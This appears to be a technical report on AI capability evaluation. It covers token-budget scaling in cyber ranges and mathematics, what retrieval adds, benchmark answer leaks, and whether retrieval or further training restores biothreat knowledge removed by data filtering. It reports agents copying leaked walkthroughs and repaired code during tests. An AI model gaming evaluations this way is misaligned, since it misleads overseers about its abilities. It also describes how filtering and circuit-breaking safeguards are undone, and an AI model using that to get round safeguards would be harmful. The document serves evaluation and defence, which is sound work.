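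The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI thought it could not calculate horizons without the cap because success rates were too high. The July estimate relies on a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from becoming extreme when there are few failures. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size is much less certain.

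A cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly as the time a human takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. On that basis, a 20-hour task needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which rise much faster than those powers imply. AISI had not yet published the analysis in July, so evaluators should not yet rely on it to choose a cap.

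#### The Last Ones

The Last Ones tests whether an agent can sustain an attack over many stages. Its 32 steps run from exploring a simulated corporate network to taking it over and stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

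The first version was still making progress at the cap of 100 million tokens. In the later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale, while the much older Sonnet 4.5 did so near the bottom. A flat curve can therefore indicate either strong or weak performance, so evaluators have to report the level along with the slope.

A budget of this size is inexpensive. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's later estimates of about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model finished the range, so these are prices for attempts, not successful attacks. The range is also easier than a well-protected network because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

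### Finding a suitable budget

The results above support a procedure that an evaluator can apply to any set of agent tasks:

1. Run every task several times with the largest cap that the evaluator can afford. Record the tokens used at each submission, whether the verifier accepted it and why the run ended.
2. Apply lower caps to the same finished runs and plot the success rate against the logarithm of the tokens.
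3. Calculate the slope at the cap.
4. Compare one long run with several shorter ones at the same total number of tokens.
5. Calculate the cost per success at each cap, and look for the minimum.

Reusing finished runs in the second step removes a lot of noise. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends it because the lower and higher budgets are then compared on the same model, task and run. When the study instead compared separate runs of DeepSeek v4 Flash, the score was 0.9 points higher at a $4.20 cap than at $2.10, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. But an agent that can see its remaining budget may work differently under a lower cap, so it is worth repeating a few runs with the lower cap in force.

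For the third step, McFadyen and colleagues define the slope as

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate in percent at a given budget. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if the slope is below 1. By this standard, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones.

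Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It usually falls at first as the cap rises, because very short runs rarely succeed. At higher caps it can rise, as extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their harder tasks.

The invented example below applies steps two to five to 100 runs on one hard task. Each run stops when it succeeds. The last column gives the chance of at least one success if the evaluator divides 40 million tokens into independent runs of the stated length.

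| Cap per run | Runs solved | Tokens per success | Chance with 40M tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 2 | 249M | 15% |
| 10M | 15 | 64M | 48% |
| 20M | 35 | 48M | 58% |
| 40M | 42 | 69M | 42% |

The third column depends on when the runs succeeded. At a cap of 20 million tokens, the 35 successful runs used 392 million in total and the 65 failures used 1,300 million, which makes 48 million per success, the lowest of any cap. Two runs of 20 million tokens also do better than one of 40 million. But the curve is still far from flat at 40 million, where its slope is (42 − 35)/0.301, or 23 points per tenfold increase in the cap.

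The cheapest cap is therefore different from the cap needed to find a limit. The cost at the cheapest cap estimates what an attacker who can choose the run length would pay, while finding a limit requires a cap beyond the point where the curve flattens. Cost per success is most useful for one task or a narrow group of tasks, because easy tasks lower the average in a mixed set. It can then be compared with the cost of human work, as METR (2026), a research non-profit, does by plotting score against spending for both agents and people. METR expects agents to show diminishing returns sooner than people on most current tasks.

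### What a plateau shows

A flat curve shows that more tokens added little for those tasks, in that scaffold and under those stopping rules. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. A slope of 1 corresponds to a difference of only 0.3 points between half the cap and the full cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs per model in each feedback condition, one new success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, and two give 1.3. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one such success gives 5.5. Evaluators should therefore report the number of new successes in the second half of the budget as well as the slope.

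The curve may also be flat because the runs have already stopped. On SWE-Bench Pro with oracle feedback, 31% of runs ended because the model repeated its answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Almost no unsolved run was still going at 30 million tokens, so raising the cap could not have helped much, though a different prompt or a fresh start might have. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsolved runs with feedback ended at the cap, which suggests that the budget did limit them.

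Faulty tests could also cause a plateau. Single runs on SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens and ended at about 67%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would be enough to produce a ceiling near that level. The match could be a coincidence, since a broken test may accept wrong repairs instead of rejecting correct ones. Scoring a known correct solution to each unsolved task would show whether its test is at fault.

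In HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, yet resubmission added 14 points to the share of passing answers and dividing the budget among ten runs added 28. A plateau within one run therefore doesn't rule out gains from using the same tokens differently. A formal claim that a capability is out of reach, which a later section covers, needs evidence of a plateau for each way of using compute that the claim includes.

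### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

Mathematics is a second case where the result depends heavily on spending. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026 and chosen for interest and difficulty. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the verifier is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer. In the standard test, the agent gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

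A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other leading models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom divided the total budget of roughly $20,000 by two to get an expected cost of about $10,000 per resolution. They then made further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets or a different agent setup. After more than $220,000 of spending, the model had resolved five.

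| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every recorded success on the three conjectures missing from the standard score cost more than $300. Most attempts on two of them failed, so a single attempt at a higher cap could still have missed them. The budget, the number of attempts and the agent setup all changed, so we can't tell from the extra results how much each contributed. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore keep these results out of the benchmark score.

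The average of $10,000 is much too high for some problems and gives no guidance for others. Conjecture 74 cost about $160 per success and conjecture 126 about $210, with no failures on either. On 56 of the unresolved conjectures, a total of 172 completed attempts produced no successes.

Because of a pricing error, runs could exceed the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold used an older model's rates, which were about half the true ones. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later discarded a disproof of conjecture 1 because it had cost $405 at the correct prices. But the agent had seen the wrong balance throughout the run, with about $140 still showing when it had actually spent $300. It might have paced its work differently with the correct balance, so applying a lower cap afterward doesn't reliably show what it would have achieved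 under that cap.

Writing a formal proof also uses part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. An agent could find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal version.

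By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions came from outside the $300 protocol, so they do not extend its spending curve. Still, they show that one model's failure to solve 63 of the conjectures after $220,000 of attempts was a poor guide to what other efforts would solve within two months.

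## Measuring what retrieval adds

A larger token budget helps little if a task depends on a fact that only retrieval can supply. To measure how much retrieval adds, an evaluator has to find out what the model can do without documents and how much of the remaining failure comes from poor retrieval.

### How retrieval works

A retrieval system needs a store of documents and an index that makes the store searchable. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, describe a typical setup. A program cuts the documents into overlapping passages of 900 tokens, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector q, and the index looks for the passages whose vectors d give the highest value of

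score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

All the vectors have length one, so the highest possible score is 1, when the two vectors are identical. The program puts the five highest-scoring passages into the model's context, ahead of the question. Other systems rank passages by the words they share with the query, and many add a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate passage with the question and reorders the list.

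Early systems retrieved passages by a fixed procedure. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, 2020) gave a model passages from Wikipedia. RETRO (2022) showed that a model with a very large store of text to retrieve from could match a larger model without one.

In newer research agents, the model writes its own queries. Each search returns a ranked list of web addresses with short extracts. The model chooses a page to open, reads it and decides what to look up next. One such agent averaged 6 to 16 turns per question in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agents in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) need no index because they search the files with terminal commands.

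### Retrieving from the training data

Retrieving documents can help a model even if it has already trained on them. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics. They then let each model retrieve from the same datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, retrieval raised the smallest model's accuracy from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%.

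To express these gains as training compute, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ x − log₁₀ x₀)))

Here, x is the training compute in arithmetic operations and x₀ is 2.48 × 10²². A model that guesses among four options scores 0.25, and the curve levels off at 0.94. The curve reaches 81.9% at 2.11 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 2.88 times the compute the largest model used. The average multiplier for the five models was 4.86.

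The multiplier fell from 7.17 for the second-smallest model to 2.88 for the largest, but the method exaggerates the decline. It compares a point on the fitted curve with the model's actual compute, and the largest model scored about 1.4 points below the curve. Reading both scores off the curve instead gives multipliers of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9, from the smallest model to the largest. The benefit still shrinks with scale, but the decline nearly stops among the larger models. The last value relies on extending the curve beyond any model Fang and colleagues trained.

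The datasets contained text from 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers discarded every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 question. The MMLU gain hardly changed. The MATH-500 gain shrank but remained substantial. This filter can miss a reworded or translated question, so it rules out only exact copying. The researchers did not apply it to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions where the task is to find the stated fact.

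A second experiment used the same store with a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It shows how much the gain from retrieval varies by benchmark and how retrieval combines with a majority vote over several sampled answers.

| Benchmark | No documents | Vote only | Retrieval only | Retrieval and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.5% | – | 74.0% | – |
| MMLU | 71.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
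| MATH-500 | 48.7% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| GPQA | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

On MMLU and MATH-500, the gain from using both is close to the sum of the separate gains. Fang and colleagues also report a multiplier of 11 for MMLU, but that figure includes the effects of voting and of deliberately varying the documents. Retrieval with reranking alone gives a multiplier of 3.56.

### Whether larger models gain more or less

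Fang and colleagues gave their larger models proportionally more training data, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Singh and colleagues varied the two independently. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then varied the size of the store. They summarise the gain from retrieval as

gain = C × N^(−δ) × (T/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

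where N is the number of parameters in billions, T is the number of training tokens per parameter and R is the size of the store in billions of tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to each benchmark. The gain is the fall in the correct answer's perplexity, a measure that decreases as the model gives that answer a higher probability. On SimpleQA, δ is 0.81, so a model ten times as large would get less than a sixth of the gain if T and R stayed the same.

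Accuracy followed the opposite pattern, with larger and more heavily trained models gaining more on all six multiple-choice benchmarks that allowed a stable fit. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose retrieval raises the probability a small model gives to the right answer from 0.1% to 1%, while a wrong answer stays at 5%. If we treat perplexity as one divided by the probability of the right answer, it falls from 1,000 to 100, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. For a larger model, retrieval raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, while the leading wrong answer stays at 25%. Perplexity falls only from 5 to 3.3, but the model now chooses correctly. An evaluator who wants to know what a system can do therefore needs to measure accuracy, because perplexity can give the wrong impression of which models benefit.

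For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from their own training data gave 72–92% of the perplexity gain from retrieving unseen documents, so most of the benefit did not depend on new information. A small store, with one token per model parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. This result comes from averages over general benchmarks, so it doesn't show that a small store is enough when a task depends on one rare document.

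*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) reviews both studies and lists three possible reasons for a retrieval gain. The documents may contain new information, they may make familiar information easier to use, or the model may benefit from the extra computation it does while reading them. Because both studies retrieve from training data, they show that new information is not the main reason. They don't separate easier access from extra computation. Giving the model irrelevant passages of the same length would be one way to do so, but neither study reports this control.

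Emadi also cautions that the multiplier compares only training compute and does not measure savings for the whole system. Building the index and reading the retrieved passages also take compute. By the formula that Singh and colleagues use, embedding the store of about 1.2 trillion tokens in the study by Fang and colleagues would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute but only 0.2% of the largest model's. The compute used for reading passages keeps growing as the system answers more questions.

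Both studies retrieve once per question and use models that are small by current standards. Their results are good reason to expect a gain from retrieval, but an evaluator can't use their multipliers to predict how much a current research agent will gain.

### A test with three conditions

A more direct method is to run the same tasks under three conditions:

1. The model gets no documents.
2. The system retrieves documents for itself.
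3. The evaluator puts the right documents into the context by hand.

The model, scorer, token budget and number of attempts should be the same throughout. Suppose the system solves 30% of the tasks without documents, 55% with its own retrieval and 70% with the supplied documents. The supplied documents add 40 percentage points, and the system's own retrieval adds 25, or 62.5% of that gain. Better retrieval might add the other 15. The system may fail the remaining 30% of tasks because the model can't do the required reasoning, the supplied documents are inadequate or the scorer is faulty.

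Retrieval captures much more of the available gain in some systems than in others. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which tests research agents on a fixed store of documents, GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions when it retrieved by word matching and 93.49% when it received all the relevant documents, so poor retrieval was the main obstacle. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.5% to 73.7% with its own retrieval, in a slightly different setup from the table above. It reached 85.2% when Fang and colleagues added the benchmark's cited sources to a store of Wikipedia pages. The system still had to find those sources, so this only approximates the third condition, but by this estimate retrieval had already captured about 86% of the available gain.

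The quality of the store matters too. With a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, the same system scored only 55.4% on SimpleQA. A newer copy that kept more of the tables and information boxes raised this to 69.0%. An evaluator should check that the store contains the needed text before attributing a low score to the model or the index.

#### When retrieval makes results worse

A net gain can hide losses on individual tasks. The 25-point gain in the invented example could combine 30 points of new successes with 5 points of new failures, so the evaluator should compare the conditions task by task.

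*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how large the losses can be. Without tools, six models solved an average of 26.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer from a document store and let the models search the rest. The average fell to 6.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to misleading documents that led models away from answers they already knew. Part of it may be reasonable caution, since a model may withhold a correct guess when it finds no support for it.

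This matters for estimating how often retrieval finds the right documents. If a failed retrieval leaves the success rate at 30%, the share r of successful retrievals in the invented example satisfies

30 × (1 − r) + 70 × r = 55

which gives r = 62.5%. If a failed retrieval lowers the success rate to 10%, the same calculation gives 75%. Both estimates assume that documents help as much when the system finds them as when the evaluator supplies them.

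Models often fail to use the evidence they retrieve. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, models used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it in fewer than a third of cases. An evaluator can measure this problem by adding a condition in which the right documents appear among irrelevant ones, as *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) does. If adding the irrelevant documents lowers the score, the model has trouble selecting evidence, even when nothing is wrong with the index.

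#### Why supplied documents do not set a ceiling

The score with supplied documents is a lower bound on how much documents could help the model. The evaluator may have missed a more useful page, such as a worked example, that the system or an attacker would find. Supplying all the documents at once can also cause failures. In BrowseComp-Plus, the relevant documents for 50 questions were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window. An agent that retrieves a few pages at a time might have answered those questions.

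A system may even do better with its own retrieval than with the supplied documents, so the 70% in the invented example doesn't show that the other 30% of tasks are out of reach.

### When the answers are online

The main error in measuring retrieval is counting answers the system found ready-made. A benchmark's questions and answers often appear together on data-sharing sites, forums or revision pages. An agent that opens such a page can copy the answer without doing the task.

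Wang and colleagues measured how often the agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened web pages that gave the answers to questions from six medical benchmarks. They compared the wording of each page with the question, and used another model to judge whether the page gave the answer. The agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a widely copied set of exam questions, and to between 1% and 8% in each of the other five benchmarks.

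Web access raised the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. Excluding the questions with detected leaks lowers the 87.3% to about 84.9%, so copied answers probably account for only a minority of the gain. However, the detector found only 83% of the leaks on one benchmark that people checked by hand.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of those 149 questions, and those three could raise the score by at most two percentage points.

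Frequent exposure to leaked answers does not necessarily raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam. Its accuracy was 99% with web access and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised it only slightly. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how often leaks occur and how much the score changes.

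Agents find leaked solutions to practical tasks too. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents looking up walkthroughs for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked at newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. At least 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench runs succeeded this way. These rates barely affect an average score, but a single copied solution to the hardest task could lead evaluators to set the lower bound on the system's ability too high.

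Whether a solution found through retrieval should count depends on the threat. If an attacker wants to exploit a known flaw, a published exploit is part of what retrieval offers. A walkthrough for a target invented for a test doesn't give the attacker that kind of help with a real target.

#### Preventing and detecting leaks

The most controlled remedy is a fixed store with no access to the live web. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents, including many that look relevant but are not. Every system searches the same documents, and the evaluator knows which of them contain the evidence. A store this small may make retrieval easier than on the web. *CORE* (2026) therefore also tests its agent on the same questions with a store of 553 million documents from a web collection that other researchers built independently of the benchmark.

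Limiting an agent to reputable sources is less reliable. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to use curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no leaked answers in the MedQA test, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

New questions avoid both answers already online and facts the model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on the older BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of the questions in each set, which suggests that the new ones are not much harder to research. This works only temporarily, because later models may learn the facts and people may publish the answers.

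Some agents need internet access for legitimate reasons, such as installing software packages. NIST had allowed it for this purpose on SWE-bench Verified, but it also let agents download repaired code. Evaluators can provide approved copies of the packages, block known solution pages, and record every search and opened page. NIST found that automatic review of these records worked better when the reviewing system had the intended solutions. It also suggests that developers share solutions only on request, to keep them away from agents and out of training data.

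### Tasks that need more than facts

Comparing a system's scores with no documents and with supplied documents shows how much a lack of information limits it. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points on BrowseComp but by only 5.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, which relies more on expert reasoning. Kimi K2.6 and Seed 2.0 also gained less than ten points on that exam. The agents did their own retrieval, so these small gains could still reflect missing documents. Supplying the right documents would show whether they do.

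Singh and colleagues ran a stronger test, putting the correct answer into the retrieval query to help the index find relevant passages. This improved results on SimpleQA and on a benchmark of everyday knowledge, but made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that usually contain all the facts needed to solve them. The passages retrieved for these problems were often worksheets, forum posts or product listings.

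A task's subject doesn't reliably predict whether documents will help. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about eight points on MATH-500, and from 28.3% to 36.0% on GPQA's physics questions. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the average compute multiplier on MMLU was 6.2 for science and mathematics and 2.5 for the humanities. A passage may supply a method or a similar worked problem as well as a fact, so evaluators should test whether documents help with reasoning instead of assuming that they don't.

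*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* separates a model's need for information from its need for help using that information. Its scientific problems can't be solved from the instructions alone, but can be solved with the right concepts. If a model fails after receiving those concepts, retrieving more background is unlikely to help. The model may instead need more attempts, a way to check its steps, or further training.

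A text-based test can't measure practical skill. A model with the right paper in its context may describe a laboratory procedure correctly, but a beginner who follows the description may still contaminate the sample or misjudge a result. To find out whether the description helps, researchers have to observe people doing the work, as they did in the biology trial covered in the next section.

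## Checking whether retrieval restores knowledge left out of training

Some developers remove text on dangerous subjects from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard, called data filtering, is especially attractive for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. But a filtered model may still be able to use a fact it never learned if that fact appears in a document it is given. An evaluator who tests the model only without documents may therefore conclude that it lacks a capability it would have with retrieval.

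### What filtering removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on the same data with most documents related to biological threats removed. All the models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering is the main difference between them.

The filter first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. Around 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest, 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier re-examined the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of the total. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation.

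O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores about 25% in every row of the table.

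| Test | No filter | Milder filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

When models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered scores to about chance. With the options shown, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the options, and some from relevant documents that the filter missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls the difficulty of labelling so much text accurately a critical problem for the method. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full benchmark, so the scores are limited evidence about how filtering would affect a large current model.

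O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether further training would quickly restore the missing knowledge. After training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after initial training. The researchers acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not a large amount, and suggest that collecting expert text might take an attacker more effort than the training.

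### What documents restored

To test the effect of retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, compares the open-book version to retrieval with perfect results and suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because models do best with relevant knowledge in both their weights and their context.

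The filtered models could therefore still read about the subject. But the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so the result doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine several papers, notice that one of them is wrong or work out why an experiment failed. Those abilities might depend on the tens of millions of documents the filter removed, and a few retrieved pages might not replace them.

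Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking made filtered models less likely to answer correctly in the open-book test, even though the abstract was in their context. Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of harmless text mostly unchanged. But no combination of safeguards was effective when the researchers trained the models further on relevant text and also gave them the open-book test. Circuit breaking is therefore more useful when a developer keeps the weights private and users can't retrain the model.

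In that setting, a developer could even benefit from documents restoring knowledge. EleutherAI suggests giving a filtered model access to a sensitive database only when it is working for trusted users. For open-weight models, the same effect is a weakness, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists online retrieval among the limits on what any change to training can guarantee.

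### Later work on filtering

Two later studies used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and compared this with removing whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute when words and phrases were removed, and about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both differences in compute grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers who want to filter the training data of larger models.

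A factor of 7,000 measures what the model knows from its weights alone. It doesn't predict the open-book score, because a single page can supply a fact that would otherwise take a great deal of training to learn.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that further training can close the gap much faster than *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. Its largest filtered model, with about one billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi then tried a stronger safeguard by also adding regular steps to the original training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, still only about 0.01% of the original training.

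Much of the contrast with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so the two figures do not give a general estimate of how long the effect of filtering lasts. An evaluator should measure recovery by success on the tasks of concern.

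### What people can do with the internet alone

A model that regains knowledge through retrieval may still provide little uplift. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly. This is a good argument about a single fact that is easy to find, but it is weaker if the model finds sources the person would not have known to look for, or explains how to apply them. To settle the question, researchers have to compare what people achieve with the internet alone to what they achieve with both the internet and a model.

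*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. For this group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

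Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). In the internet-only group, 55.3% of people succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

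Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate harm, no effect or more than a doubling. The group with access was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and completed cell culture about six days sooner on average. This suggests that access gave some help that the final completion rates did not capture.

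The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on the core sequence. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above what they observed. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people per group (at 5% significance and 80% power), four times as many as took part.

Conversation records help explain why the models did not add more. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. About 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Beginners may learn a manual technique more easily by watching it than by reading about it.

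#### Why the trial does not cover later models

Participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. A later model that makes fewer errors in genetic sequences could remove one of the main obstacles, and a better interface could help beginners ask for what they need. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is also little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer more easily.

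The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so completing every task did not show that someone could carry out a whole project. The trial also compared participants who had access to models with those who did not, so it can't show how much filtering the training data would have reduced any help the models gave.

### The test to run

To find out whether retrieval undoes filtering, an evaluator needs a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Both should attempt the same tasks with no documents, with a controlled set of documents and with live web access, as in the three-condition test from the previous section. A group of people with a search engine should also attempt the tasks. The tasks can cover a harmless subject that the developer has filtered out of the training data in the same way. In the invented results below, the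 people solve 65% of the tasks.

| Condition | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Open book, controlled documents | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Live web | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The filtered model gains 58 points from the controlled documents, but the unfiltered one gains 32 as well, so most of that help has nothing to do with filtering. A better measure of what retrieval restores is how much of the gap between the models it closes:

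share of the gap closed = 1 − (U₁ − F₁) / (U₀ − F₀)

U₀ and F₀ are the closed-book scores of the unfiltered and filtered models, and U₁ and F₁ are their scores with documents. The controlled documents close 87% of the gap and the live web closes 67%. If both models score close to 100% with documents, the gap between them will be small however much expertise the filtered model lacks. The evaluator therefore has to include tasks that require using several documents or judging which ones to trust.

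The live-web condition needs the same precautions against leaked answers as any other retrieval test, and its result holds only for what was online when the test ran.

Comparing the models with people can change the conclusion. In this example, the unfiltered model with web access scores 15 points higher than people with a search engine, and the filtered model with web access scores 5 points higher. Retrieval restores most of the missing knowledge, but filtering still removes two-thirds of the model's advantage over people.

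Whether a model outscores people on a set of questions is only a rough guide to uplift, because a person would use the model and a search engine together. For the most important tasks, the evaluator should randomly assign people to use a search engine alone, with the filtered model, or with the unfiltered model. Completion rates were low in the laboratory trial, so it would help to run a pilot first to find tasks that a reasonable share of the group with only a search engine can finish. Recording time and intermediate steps would also show help that a pass-or-fail score misses.

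Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers in every condition, because retrieval can change a model's willingness to answer. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that models with retrieval produced harmful outputs up to twice as often as the same models without it, a difference in willingness rather than ability.

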